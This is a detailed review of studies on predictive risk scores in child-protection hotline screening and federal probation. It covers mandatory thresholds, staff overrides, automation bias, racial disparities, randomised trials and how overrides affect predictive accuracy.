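The 2020 figures compared false flags with flags in general. Two years later, De-Arteaga and colleagues reanalysed the data by comparing families with a false flag to similar families with no flag, which is a better test of whether the flag itself influenced staff. They were less reassured by the result. The odds of an investigation were about twice as high with the false flag (a coefficient of 0.721 on the log-odds scale). Staff may therefore have resisted false flags more than true ones and still have investigated families they would otherwise have left alone.

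These families' later outcomes fit that reading. When staff investigated a family under a mistaken flag, the odds that the family would be offered services or have an old case reopened were roughly a quarter of those for similar families. The researchers see a tendency towards automation bias when the screen showed the mandatory flag, and suggest that the need for a supervisor's approval may have caused errors of commission.

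These results are based on 41 families. The 95% interval for the coefficient runs from -0.021 to 1.464, so the data are compatible with a false flag that made no difference and with one that quadrupled the odds of an investigation. When the researchers added the separate effect of a displayed score that was too high, the combined effect had a p-value of 0.02, which is significant at the usual 0.05 level but not at the stricter 0.01 level they had chosen. The 2020 comparison is no more certain. If that sample also held about 41 false flags, the difference between 57% and 66% is about four families, and a simple 95% interval around the 57% would run from about 42% to 72%.

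Some of the 41 flags may have been correct at the time. The recalculated scores could differ from the displayed ones because the county had since updated a case, for instance by naming a different person as the suspected perpetrator. A flag based on the first suspect would then count as an error, although nobody at the hotline could have known that the suspect would change.

The data also record only the final decision, so they can't distinguish a screener who believed a false flag from one who doubted it but gave up on an override or was refused one. The first case is automation bias in the usual sense, while the second is an effect of the supervisor-only rule and needs a different remedy.

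So 41 cases can justify suspicion and an audit of flagged reports, but they can't show how much harm the rule did. The contrast with the missing flags still matters. Nearly all the favourable evidence about this hotline comes from decisions to investigate, which needed no special permission, while the one warning sign comes from decisions that needed it.

### Does experience help?

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff coped with the glitch because they could still read the original records and because many had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The second reason adds weight to Veale's worry about staff turnover. The researchers also wonder about the effect of showing staff only a score, with no explanation. A list of the reasons behind the score might have exposed the missing records, or it might have persuaded staff that they didn't need to look further.

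Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, used 28,736 reports from December 2016 to December 2019 to test the role of experience. They sorted the hotline's 76 screeners into 11 seniors, who had worked there before the tool was introduced, 16 juniors, who had arrived afterward, and 49 temporary or occasional workers. The seniors handled 41% of the reports.

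Junior screeners were less inclined to recommend an investigation, but their decisions followed the score slightly more closely. At a typical score of 13, reports handled by juniors were investigated about six percentage points less often than comparable reports handled by seniors. Each extra point on the score raised the chance of an investigation by 0.8 percentage points for seniors and 1.1 for juniors. This difference is small and may not come from experience, since supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave the more complex cases to senior screeners.

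Cheng and Chouldechova studied how staff handled the glitch, using both the displayed and the correct scores for 14,475 reports up to July 2018. At the same displayed score, staff investigated about 12 percentage points more often when that score was too low, but only about 4 points less often when it was too high. For reports without a flag, juniors and temporary workers compensated for scores that were too low as well as seniors did. This is reassuring about turnover, though the juniors sat in the same room as people who had worked without the tool, and could ask them.

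Staff therefore found high scores harder to discount even when no override was needed. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff may prefer a needless investigation to a missed case, and that overestimates may be harder to recognise. Both explanations would also apply to the 41 false flags, so the need for a supervisor's override is not the only possible explanation for how staff handled them.

Among the 1,494 flagged reports, the exact score didn't matter much. When a flagged score was too high, supervisors approved an investigation about five percentage points less often if a senior screener had handled the report. They made no clear allowance for other screeners. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that senior screeners may be better at arguing for a closure, in which case the success of an override would depend partly on who asked for it. But the difference between the groups could easily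 be chance, and they draw no firm conclusion from it.

### Why workers disagreed with the score

Decision records can show that a worker departed from the score, but they rarely show why. Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37 hours at the hotline, watching and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. By then the county had used the tool for about five years and had moved to Version 2, so these workers were describing the later "high-risk protocol" rather than the flags from the glitch period.

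Both screeners and supervisors said they mostly overrode a score because of what the caller had described. The model's input includes the broad type of allegation, such as truancy or a caregiver's drug use, but not the details the screener hears. In one case the researchers watched, the screener set aside the criminal record of a parent who had stayed out of trouble for ten years and seemed to have started a new life. One supervisor said wrong scores were easy to spot when the only complaint was that a teenager was missing school. The score might be high because of records from several public services, but those records had no bearing on whether the teenager went to class.

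A worker can want to override a score without thinking it is wrong. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), by a team that overlaps with Kawakami's, describes a family that scored 20 and had a long history with the county. A judge had asked for the hotline to look into the family after the child appeared at a juvenile probation hearing. The screener wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody and an investigation would achieve nothing. In another case, the software recommended closing a report that a mother was withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine. The screener wanted to override the recommendation because the allegation was serious and somebody had made a similar one before.

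Several workers objected to the prediction itself. They saw their job as finding out whether a child was safe now, and did not know what to do with the chance of a removal within two years. One pointed out that an investigation by the county raises that chance, since only the county can remove a child. Others found the score useful when they were undecided. One supervisor said a high score could settle an "iffy" case, and a screener admitted to following it more when in a hurry.

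Workers may misjudge how much the score influences them. One screener told the researchers that it had never changed her recommendation. They then saw her switch from closing a report to investigating it after she saw a high score. She said she had to, but the score was below the mandatory threshold, so no rule required her to switch.

### How little they knew about the model

Most of the workers could not say which data the model used or how much each item counted. Their training, years earlier, had mainly covered how to run the tool. The county publishes long technical documents about the AFST, but it deliberately told its staff little because it feared they would adjust what they entered to get the score they wanted.

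Staff experimented to work out what affected the score. They bet on what a score would be before running the tool, or ran it without a relative and then again with the relative included. Kawakami and colleagues found that the resulting theories were often right, such as that repeated reports and younger children raise a score. But workers also thought that adding people to a report always raised the score, when adding children lowers it slightly. One screener said that the allegation made no difference, then saw the score rise after adding new allegations. A supervisor had once seen a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs.

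Workers used their theories about the tool to decide which scores to distrust. A worker who believes a score is high only because two divorced parents keep reporting each other will discount it, which is a mistake if something else is raising it. The county's secrecy probably didn't prevent much gaming, since staff were already rerunning the tool with different inputs, but it left them less able to tell a good reason for an override from a bad one.

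### The cost of disagreeing

Workers had attended or heard about monthly meetings where the county's analytics team reviewed how often they overrode the mandatory protocol. None knew of a limit on overrides, but several felt they had exceeded an unspoken one in some months. "Someone's watching", one supervisor said. Some screeners and supervisors told Kawakami and colleagues that they sometimes agreed with a high score against their own judgement. One described a familiar situation in which a minor allegation gets a high score because of the family's history, and the screener asks whether she has to send it for investigation. The supervisor talks it through with her, aware that the analytics team might accuse them of not using the tool.

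A monthly count of overrides is a crude review because it includes sound and careless overrides alike. The easiest way to look better is to override less, including in cases where the worker is most confident.

Overriding the protocol also requires a written reason. The tool's designers wanted this step to make people slow down and think, and the text was also meant to tell the county about possible errors in the model. The workers found it tedious and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. Often nobody replied, and workers said the replies they did get usually explained why the score had been right. Some gave up commenting. "The input does not feel like a two-way street", one said. An agency that treats override reasons this way still makes staff write them, but loses its best source of information about where its model fails.

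The caseworkers who carry out the investigations added pressure in the opposite direction by complaining about being sent to families who didn't need a visit. One supervisor had approved some of those visits only because of pressure to follow the protocol, and found this hard to explain to the caseworkers, who never see the score. The same supervisor closed a report with a score of 13, partly to spare them the work.

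Thirteen people in one office can't show how common any of this was. They were describing how the rules felt to them, and the county may never have intended a limit on overrides. But supervisors, who have the authority to lift the flag, also reported the pressure and believed that somebody was counting their overrides. This matters because a supervisor-only rule assumes that supervisors are freer to disagree with the score than frontline workers are.

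The workers also thought they disagreed with the tool less than they used to. If they were right, the good results from the glitch may not hold today, because they come from the first year and a half, when workers disagreed with the tool more often.

### Did overrides widen or narrow the racial gap?

Black children make up a far larger share of the hotline's reports than of the county's population, and staff have long investigated reports about them more often than reports about white children. Three research teams have studied how the tool affected this gap in investigation rates, and their main findings seem to conflict. Cheng and colleagues say that workers more than halved the gap, while De-Arteaga and colleagues say that the tool did not change it. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) say in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that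 the tool reduced it.

Much of the conflict comes from differences in what each team compared. Cheng and colleagues compared the staff's decisions with those of an imaginary hotline that investigates every child who scores 15 or more and closes the rest of the cases. That hotline would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children. De-Arteaga and colleagues made a similar comparison, but their imaginary hotline investigates the highest-scoring reports until it reaches the staff's overall investigation rate.

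| | Black children | White or other children | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheng and colleagues: before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Staff using the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| Algorithm alone | 71% | 51% | 20 |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues: before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 |
| Staff using the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 |
| Algorithm alone | 66% | 51% | 15 |

The first team counts children and the second counts reports, so their figures differ. Both find that staff using the tool produced a smaller gap than the algorithm would have alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that this comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the AFST to work without people. The objection is fair if the question is how the tool affected families in Allegheny. But a mandatory threshold moves a hotline part of the way towards letting the algorithm decide alone,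 and Cheng and colleagues recommend caution about such "soft" automation for this reason.

The imaginary hotline's gap also depends on the cut-off. The team chose 15 because it marks the start of the tool's "high risk" band and leads to about as many investigations as the staff ordered. Of the cut-offs they tried, from 10 to 20, 15 gave the second-largest gap. The staff's gap was also smaller than the imaginary hotline's at every other cut-off they tried.

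The staff mostly weren't trying to reduce the racial gap. Three of the four supervisors said they did not consider race, and one called the reduction "not the intention, just the outcome". Workers thought some scores were too high and others too low, for families of both races. Many believed the tool scored families too high for having used public services. Black families in the county have more records of such use, so discounting those records would narrow the gap even if nobody intended it. However, five screeners said they made allowance for callers who report Black families too readily.

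The staff appeared less accurate than the imaginary hotline: they were right about 46.5% of children, while it would have been right about 51.0%. However, Cheng and colleagues defined "right" by whether somebody reported the child again within two months or the county removed the child within two years. Those outcomes are close to what the tool was built to predict, while the staff were judging immediate safety. The screening decision can also affect both outcomes.

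The other disagreement is about what changed after the tool launched in August 2016. Rittenhouse and colleagues studied reports from 2010 to 2020 and found that, before the launch, staff investigated reports involving Black children 11 percentage points more often than reports involving white children. Among reports with the same risk score, which staff could not yet see, the gap was 6 points. After the launch, the overall gap in investigations shrank by 3.3 points. The gap in removals from home within three months shrank by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. Both changes were concentrated among high-risk reports, where the default is to investigate.

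De-Arteaga and colleagues found no change, but their results fit a fall of this size better than the headline suggests. Their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a drop of three points. For the highest-scoring reports they in fact point to a narrower gap, though not to a statistically significant degree. Their data also end in December 2017, and in that period the glitch hid more than two-thirds of the flags. If the default is what narrows the gap, a study of months when it seldom applied would be expected to find little. Rittenhouse and colleagues had two to three more years of data, including Version 2 and the period after the repair. (Cheng and colleagues treat the displayed scores as correct from the end of 2017, while Cheng and Chouldechova date the repair to February 2019.)

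A default based on the score could narrow the gap even though the algorithm alone would widen it, probably because the original gap had two sources. Black children had high scores more often, and staff also treated Black and white children with the same score differently. A default for high scores counters the second source by making it harder to close a white family's report when a Black family with the same score would get an investigation. Full automation would remove the second source, but every decision would then depend on the score, so the first source would matter much more. On this account, the gap was smallest when the default was combined with the override.

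An agency could narrow the gap by investigating white families for no reason, so a smaller gap is not automatically an improvement. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that missed cases and needless investigations became less common for both Black and white children. The fall in missed cases came from high-risk reports, and the fall in needless investigations came from low- and medium-risk ones. They judge errors by whether the child was later removed, so this evidence has the same weakness as the tool's target.

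Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, who wrote that most favourable study with a third researcher, led the team that built the AFST. Chouldechova, who worked on both glitch studies and the study of experience, had earlier written a paper with Vaithianathan on the tool's development and fairness. Cheng and Kawakami's teams got their access from the county but did their analyses independently of it. The developers' interest in the result is a reason to want a replication, but their study is also the best suited to showing what the tool changed, because it follows real decisions for several years before and after the launch. The county introduced the tool for every screener at once, alongside other changes, so the study has no group of screeners who worked without the flag in the same months. Its findings therefore depend on the assumption that the gap would otherwise have stayed on its earlier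 course.

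## Child protection trials in which the score only advises

Allegheny launched its score and its trigger together, so its results can't be used to distinguish the effect of the information in the score from the effect of the default. Other American counties have given staff a score they are free to ignore. If staff make better decisions with the score, an agency has less reason to make disagreement difficult, but the case for a trigger is stronger if they ignore it.

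*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) and *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) report randomised trials, in which chance decided which cases came with a score. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares screening meetings where staff could see a score with meetings where they could not. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studies transcripts of what workers said when a score came up.

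| | Place and design | Who saw the score | Default attached? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grimon and Mills | A large Colorado county, randomised by household | Screening teams of about five, led by a supervisor | No, and staff did not have to look at the score |
| Baron and colleagues | Northampton County, randomised | Supervisors | The abstract mentions none |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | A large western county, mornings against afternoons | A supervisor and up to three caseworkers | No |
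| Eiermann and colleagues | Douglas County, Colorado, transcripts from a randomised trial | Teams of caseworkers | No, though a supervisor could review the decision |

The tools in Douglas County, the other Colorado county and the western county use the same scale as the AFST and predict much the same outcome. They rely mostly on the family's past contact with child protection and, unlike the later version of the AFST, do not use the current allegation.

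### Fewer injuries without more investigations

Grimon and Mills ran their trial from November 2020 to March 2022. The first time someone reported a household, software decided at random whether staff would see the household's scores, and that decision also applied to any later reports. The trial covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. On weekday mornings, teams of social workers heard each caller's account read aloud. Someone, typically the supervisor, then looked up the scores, and the team talked until everyone agreed on what to do. Nobody faced consequences for not using the tool, but the teams' notes mention a score in at least 73% of the cases that had one.

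The researchers judged the decisions by statewide hospital records, which are a better test than removals from home because the agency is involved in removals. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 3.4 fewer per 100 children. This result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.068). In an earlier version of the paper, Grimon and Mills reported a 29% reduction.

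Grimon and Mills's main measure is a "harm index" that combines injuries with five other kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment, such as exposure to drugs and avoidable trips to the emergency room. They chose the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the way of combining them. The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), about a ninth of the gap between the children whom the county took into foster care during the trial and everybody else. All six kinds of visit became less common, though no single fall is significant at the 5% level. The trial is fairly good evidence that the score prevented some harm, but it gives only a rough idea of how much.

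Staff investigated about 30% of reports with or without the tool, and they investigated high-scoring children about as often as low-scoring ones. They therefore did not achieve this result by investigating more children with high scores.

Instead, the teams got better at choosing among children with similar scores. Investigators, who did not normally know the scores, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the tool, compared with 6% when it did not. Children whose cases the teams closed without a visit also came to slightly less harm afterwards when the team had the tool (0.06 standard deviations, significant only at the 10% level). Random assignment had made the two groups of families similar, so this difference suggests that teams with the tool were better at recognising who didn't need a visit.

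Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, leaving them more attention for what was happening now. There is some support for this in the notes, where teams with the tool were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about four points more likely to use words such as "new" or "prior". Nearly all the benefit came in harder cases, such as those where the notes contained a question mark or a word like "unclear". But the researchers cannot rule out that a number of any size would have reminded teams to think about the family's past, in which case the tool's benefit had little to do with whether a family scored 17 or 18.

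They also give a reason why staff might sensibly decline to investigate a child who scores 20, the highest score. About 30% of these children had an investigation in the previous year, and another might add little. Allegheny's screeners raised a similar objection to mandatory flags on families with an open case.

Baron and colleagues randomised 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months to test the effect of showing supervisors a risk score alongside the standard case records. When supervisors saw the score, children at the highest predicted risk received more services and went into foster care more often, while little changed for children at lower risk. Later referrals for maltreatment fell.

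These supervisors have roughly the same role as the people who can lift a flag in Allegheny, and they acted on high scores although, as far as the abstract indicates, nobody required them to. It is harder to say whether they were right to do so, because more foster care is not a benefit in itself. The fall in later referrals is better evidence, but some of it may have occurred only because a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that a neighbour or teacher would report.

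### Would a trigger have done better?

Grimon and Mills also asked whether the Colorado teams should have followed the score more closely. State law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the score, so the trial could not include a group in which the algorithm decided alone. Instead, they estimated the results of such a group from the children whose teams had no score.

They ranked these children by the score that the teams hadn't seen, and supposed that the county investigated the top 30%. Each child then fell into one of four groups:

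- Staff and the algorithm would both investigate. The child's real outcome stands.
- Both would close the case. The real outcome stands here too.
- Staff investigated, but the algorithm would not have. Grimon and Mills assume, in the algorithm's favour, that the child would have done just as well without the visit.
- Staff closed the case, but the algorithm would have investigated. They subtract an assumed benefit from the harm the child went on to suffer. If an investigation is worth 0.5 on the harm index, a child at 0.8 drops to 0.3. Nobody can drop below the level of a child with no hospital visits.

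Grimon and Mills repeated the calculation with a range of assumed benefits. For any realistic benefit, staff who had the score did better than the algorithm alone, but the difference was within the margin of error. They conclude that people and algorithm together "would outperform" automation, but the results alone are closer to a tie with a version of the algorithm set up as favourably as possible. Their conclusion is probably right, since some children in the third group must have benefited from a visit, but the trial can't measure how many.

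A second analysis by Grimon and Mills bears more directly on Allegheny's rule. It covers children who scored 20 but whose cases the teams had closed, the cases a mandatory threshold would reopen. Where teams had no score, these children's later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so a forced investigation would probably have helped some of them. Where teams could see the score, the children's later harm was only about 0.1 standard deviations above average (p = 0.07 for the difference). Those teams still closed many cases that scored 20, but mostly the right ones. On this evidence, a mandatory threshold would have added little, because staff who used the score as they saw fit had already captured most of the possible gain.

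The trigger would also have required many more investigations. About 28% of the children in the trial scored between 16 and 20. If they were spread evenly over those five scores, and the county closed 70% of cases at each score without investigating, a threshold of 18 would have flagged about 17% of children and required investigations of another 12% of all children. The county's investigation rate would have risen from 30% to about 42% before any overrides.

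Someone who favours a trigger could answer that a group of closed cases can look ordinary on average while containing one child in terrible danger. Allegheny set its threshold with deaths and near-fatal injuries in mind, and the trial was far too small to detect a change in events that rare. It did find a fall of about 60% in the share of children in the worst 1% of the harm index when staff had the score. Grimon and Mills had not registered that test in advance, but the result suggests that free use of the score helped with serious cases as well as routine ones.

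### Advice that fades

The benefits of voluntary advice last only as long as people pay attention to it. Haim and Vaithianathan followed a western county for almost two years after it introduced a score in December 2021. Because of a technical limit in the case management system, the score could appear in morning screening meetings but not in afternoon ones. Each team had an hour to discuss up to four reports, and could close a report, order a formal investigation, or choose a less intrusive assessment.

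Teams with the score screened in fewer low-risk reports and sent more of the low-risk families they accepted to the gentler assessment. In the researchers' most detailed model, the screen-in rate was about nine percentage points lower for reports the tool rated "low" or "medium". The researchers found no increase in the rate for high-risk reports. The effects were strongest in the first months and then weakened, although teams seemed to be consulting the score more often by then.

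This is much weaker evidence than a randomised trial. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48% of cases and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was about the same. The sessions therefore differed in some way other than the score, and the raw difference is in the opposite direction to the reported effect. Comparing the same sessions before and after the launch could have dealt with this problem. That design is mentioned in the abstract, but Haim and Vaithianathan explain in their discussion that unreliable timestamps made it impossible. The effect may also have faded because staff had learned from the score which low-risk families to leave alone and no longer needed it, or because they had stopped caring what the score was.

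Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could investigate every report rated "high" or "very high" unless the screening team overrides that default and gives its reasons. This would be less strict than Allegheny's rule, because the team would not need a supervisor's permission. It would also apply to a larger share of cases, about 35% in Haim and Vaithianathan's data, compared with the 24% that Allegheny's developers expected to flag.

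Haim and Vaithianathan's own results give little support to a presumption in favour of investigating high-risk families. The effect that faded was a reduction in investigations of low-risk families, and such a presumption would not restore it. Restoring it would require a default towards closing low-scoring reports, like Allegheny's low-risk protocol, but that could lead staff to overlook a child whose family has no record. Haim and Vaithianathan also argue that a policy based on the score would have predicted removals better than the staff's decisions did. But the tool's developers built it to predict removals, while staff have to apply a legal test to an allegation that the tool does not take into account. Vaithianathan, as a developer of the AFST, also has an interest in how such tools perform.

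A score can also put some pressure on staff without any rule. The county's screen showed each score with a colour, from green to red, but the county never told staff what to do about a particular colour. Haim and Vaithianathan compared reports just below and just above each colour boundary. Where orange turned to red, screening rates and formal investigations both rose, though the families on either side were nearly identical in risk. If the effect is real, some workers treated red as an instruction. But it may be a fluke, because the study tested four boundaries and at one of the others the screening rate moved in the opposite direction.

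### Advice that workers explain away

Recordings of screening meetings in Douglas County let researchers study how teams weighed the score's advice. The county made the recordings soon after it introduced its tool, and Eiermann and colleagues analysed transcripts covering 207 reports, some of which came with a score. Teams reviewed the family's history and the new report and reached a view before they opened the score. They were then supposed to consider the score before making a final decision.

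The teams' reactions depended on the score. If it matched their view, they noted the agreement and moved on without questioning it. Scores in the middle of the range frustrated them, because they had to choose between two actions and a 12 did not clearly support either. One worker called it "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the percentage of children at each score who later went into care, which could have helped, but the teams discussed only the score.

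Teams paid more attention to very high and very low scores, especially when these conflicted with their own view. Even then, they usually looked for reasons the tool was wrong. They said that it relied too much on the past, gave too much weight to things like alcohol, or didn't account for the family's circumstances. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the drug problems on file were old and the agency had already investigated them.

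Some of these reasons were good, because the tool did not use the current report and its score could not reflect a parent's recent relapse or a child's new injury. Other reasons were mistaken. Workers often assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised a score, but the model did not use criminal records, so a worker who discounted the score for that reason would be correcting for an error that did not exist. Allegheny's screeners had similar trouble guessing what information their model used, so the problem arises with or without a trigger.

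Eiermann and colleagues found only two reports in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had planned to close an allegation of physical abuse, but after seeing a score of 16 it reconsidered whether it could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a team had planned to close an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, the team contacted the colleagues handling that case and proposed a joint investigation. Both changes seem sensible, and in each case the team did more than it had planned.

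In a further case, a team worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision to close a report "because of the score", although no rule required this. The workers expected that disagreeing with the score might have consequences for them, so an advisory score can be harder to ignore than the policy implies.

Across all the transcripts, the researchers found no significant link between a family's score and the team's decision, which they take as confirmation that the score seldom made anyone reconsider. The score may still have been useful. In Grimon and Mills's county, decisions also hardly tracked the score, yet children did better.

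However, the two counties introduced the score at different points. In Grimon and Mills's trial, the team heard it before deliberating, so it could influence what they discussed. In Douglas County, it arrived when the discussion was mostly over, so it could only confirm or contradict the team's conclusion. Allegheny also makes screeners record a view before they see the score, which protects their independence. Neither Colorado study tested the order, but if a score helps mainly by directing attention, showing it later may make it less useful.

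The transcripts come from one county in the tool's early days, and the workers knew researchers were recording them. In the larger Douglas County trial, workers with scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases, according to Eiermann and colleagues. Grimon and Mills say that after COVID disrupted the trial, it was too small to detect effects on children.

### The comparison that is missing

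No trial has compared an advisory score with the same score plus a mandatory threshold. The studies above can show that a score sometimes helps without a mandatory threshold and that advisory scores sometimes have very little effect, but not what happens when a county that already displays a score adds a threshold, or when Allegheny removes one.

The likely effect is small, which helps explain the gap. In Grimon and Mills's trial, the score lowered the harm index by 0.05 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.025. If a trigger lowered it by half that amount again, researchers would need four times as many children to measure the additional effect equally well. That is about 18,700 children, or more than five and a half years of reports at the rate of that trial. Several counties would have to take part, and their directors would have to agree to randomize which high-scoring families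 a screener could screen out.

Until somebody does this, counties have no strong evidence for starting with a mandatory trigger. The one trial that measured children's health found a benefit without a trigger, and its simulation suggests that adding one would have achieved little more. But that county used teams of about five people who had to agree, which already guards against careless decisions. Grimon and Mills think group discussion may have contributed to their result. A hotline where one screener makes a hurried recommendation lacks that check and may benefit less from advice alone.

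### Federal money for more pilots

More agencies will soon have to decide whether a risk score should only advise staff or trigger a mandatory response. In May 2026, the Administration for Children and Families offered state, territorial and tribal child welfare agencies grants to pilot predictive analytics, under an executive order that promotes such technology (*ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics*, 2026). In August it chose ten recipients, which OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026) lists as Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Each gets roughly $600,000 for a three-year project. According to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*, only some of the projects concern hotline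 calls, while others deal with foster placements or paperwork.

The federal Administration for Children and Families' *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) cites randomised trials and other studies as signs that predictive models could improve child safety, save workers time and reduce disparities. The two randomised trials with results for children support the claim about safety, but support for the claim about disparities is thinner. Grimon and Mills found that the score seemed to remove a large racial gap in investigations of low-risk children, but their sample included only about 170 Black children. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities, but this does not show that it narrowed them.

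Alex Adams, who heads the federal agency, told StateScoop that all ten projects focus on "decision support, not decision making". A mandatory threshold could still fit that description, since Allegheny also describes its tool as support for human decisions. The funding notice, the Administration for Children and Families' *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), calls for agencies to explain how they will set risk thresholds and check that these suit the jurisdiction, "including opportunities for clinical overrides". It does not specify who should be able to override, or what burden overriding should place on them.

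Fitting a threshold to the jurisdiction will take some work. A score of 20 meant a 48% chance of removal within two years in Grimon and Mills's county and 35% in Douglas County, so a threshold copied from one to the other would apply to families at quite different levels of risk. The notice also requires a plan for evaluating each project but leaves the method to the grantee. An agency could use the money to test a mandatory trigger against an advisory score, or it could adopt either one without comparing them.

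## Probation: overrides that need a supervisor's approval

The federal courts in the United States run their own probation service, whose officers supervise people who are serving a sentence in the community or have left federal prison. Since at least 2011, an officer who disagrees with a person's risk score has been able to propose a different level of supervision, but a supervising officer has to approve the change. This is the closest parallel to Allegheny's trigger, and it is easier to study because officers can move people to a higher or lower level and researchers can check whether police later arrested them.

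### From a score to a level of supervision

The Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) estimates how likely someone is to commit another crime. In the original version, an officer scored 15 items on criminal history, education and work, drugs and alcohol, social ties, and attitude to supervision. The total, from 0 to 18, put the person in one of four risk levels: low (0 to 5), low/moderate (6 to 9), moderate (10 to 12) or high (13 or more). The courts have since added a section on violence, but the main studies of overrides use data from before that change.

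A person's risk level sets the default for how closely they are supervised. Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten (2016), in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, report that officers averaged 1.1 contacts a month for people at the low level and 3.3 for people at the high level. A contact could be a home visit or a conversation with the person's employer.

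The AFST takes its inputs from databases, whereas officers completing the PCRA have to judge some items themselves, such as the person's attitude. The PCRA score therefore reflects some of the officer's opinion before any override.

### Policy overrides and discretionary overrides

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, in *An Overview of the Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment* (2018), distinguishes two kinds of override. An officer can use a policy override for people in four groups: sex offenders, persistently violent offenders, people with severe mental illness, and young offenders with extensive criminal histories. A discretionary override covers any other reason, and the officer must write a comprehensive justification. Both kinds need a supervising officer's approval. The 2011 edition also required this approval, but it allowed policy overrides "in rare cases", which the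 2018 edition changed to "in some cases".

According to both editions, officers may use a policy override when they think the score is wrong. For sex offences, however, the override was closer to an instruction. The judiciary's policy manual recommended starting people convicted of these offences at the highest level while the officer assessed them, then lowering those who did not belong there. *Building a Risk Tool for Persons Placed on Federal Post-Conviction Supervision* (Cohen, 2023) reports that the override was at first mandatory for people convicted of offences involving sexual images of children. Many overrides in the federal data therefore reflect the person's offence more than the officer's opinion of the score.

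### Whom officers moved

Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten studied 58,524 first assessments from August 2012 to December 2013. Officers changed the risk level in 9.4% of them, and only about 2% of those changes lowered it. Part of the imbalance is unavoidable, since officers can only move a person at the low level up. But they could move people at the low/moderate level either way, and 97% of those overrides went up. Officers lowered the level for 6 of the 3,356 people rated high. In Allegheny, by contrast, supervisors overrode 39% of the mandatory flags.

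About two-thirds of the overrides were policy overrides, mostly for sex offences. Officers changed the level of 77% of people convicted of a sex offence. They changed it for 11.1% of white people and 6.4% of Black people. Nearly all of that difference came from policy overrides, as the rates for discretionary overrides were close, at 3.1% and 2.8%.

In their written justifications for discretionary overrides, officers often cited factors the PCRA already measures: drug or alcohol problems (35% of justifications), failure to comply with rules (17%), employment (12%) and criminal history (11%). Other reasons had more to do with workload, such as electronic monitoring (13%) and unpaid financial penalties (10%). An officer who has to check someone's location data will spend more time on that person whatever the risk, and may have raised the level to match.

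If officers had spotted danger that the score missed, the people they raised to the high level should have had more arrests than people with similar scores whose level they did not change. Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten checked arrests over the following year.

| Original level | Any arrest, level unchanged | Any arrest, raised to high | Violent arrest, level unchanged | Violent arrest, raised to high |
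| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 4.0% | 4.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% | 10.8% | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| Moderate | 21.0% | 21.0% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| High | 32.0% | n/a | 8.7% | n/a |

The original score predicted these people's arrests well, and the officers' changes added almost nothing.

### Measuring accuracy before and after

Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) repeated the exercise in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, following 259,571 people for two years. They used the same ranking measure as Allegheny's developers, the area under the curve (AUC). Here, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with a new arrest had a higher level than a randomly chosen person without one, with ties counting as half.

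Five invented people are enough to show how one override affects it.

| Person | Original level | Level after override | New arrest? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Low | High | No |
| B | Low | Low | No |
| C | Low/moderate | Low/moderate | No |
| D | Low/moderate | Low/moderate | Yes |
| E | Moderate | Moderate | Yes |

Pairing each person who had a new arrest (D and E) with each person who did not (A, B and C) gives six pairs. Under the original levels, the person with the arrest ranks higher in five pairs and ties in one, D with C. The tie counts as half, so the AUC is 5.5/6, or 0.92. After the override, A ranks above both D and E, so the total drops to 3.5 and the AUC to 0.58. If police had later arrested A, the same override would have raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.92. Overrides can therefore raise the AUC when officers notice real signs of risk.

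In the federal data, the AUC fell for every type of override. The figures cover only the people with an override, about a tenth of the total.

| Type of override | People | New arrest within two years | AUC, original level | AUC, after override |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy, sex offence | 12,321 | 13.6% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Policy, other | 1,931 | 23.8% | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 15.0% | 0.67 | 0.63 |
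| All | 27,480 | 15.0% | 0.67 | 0.56 |

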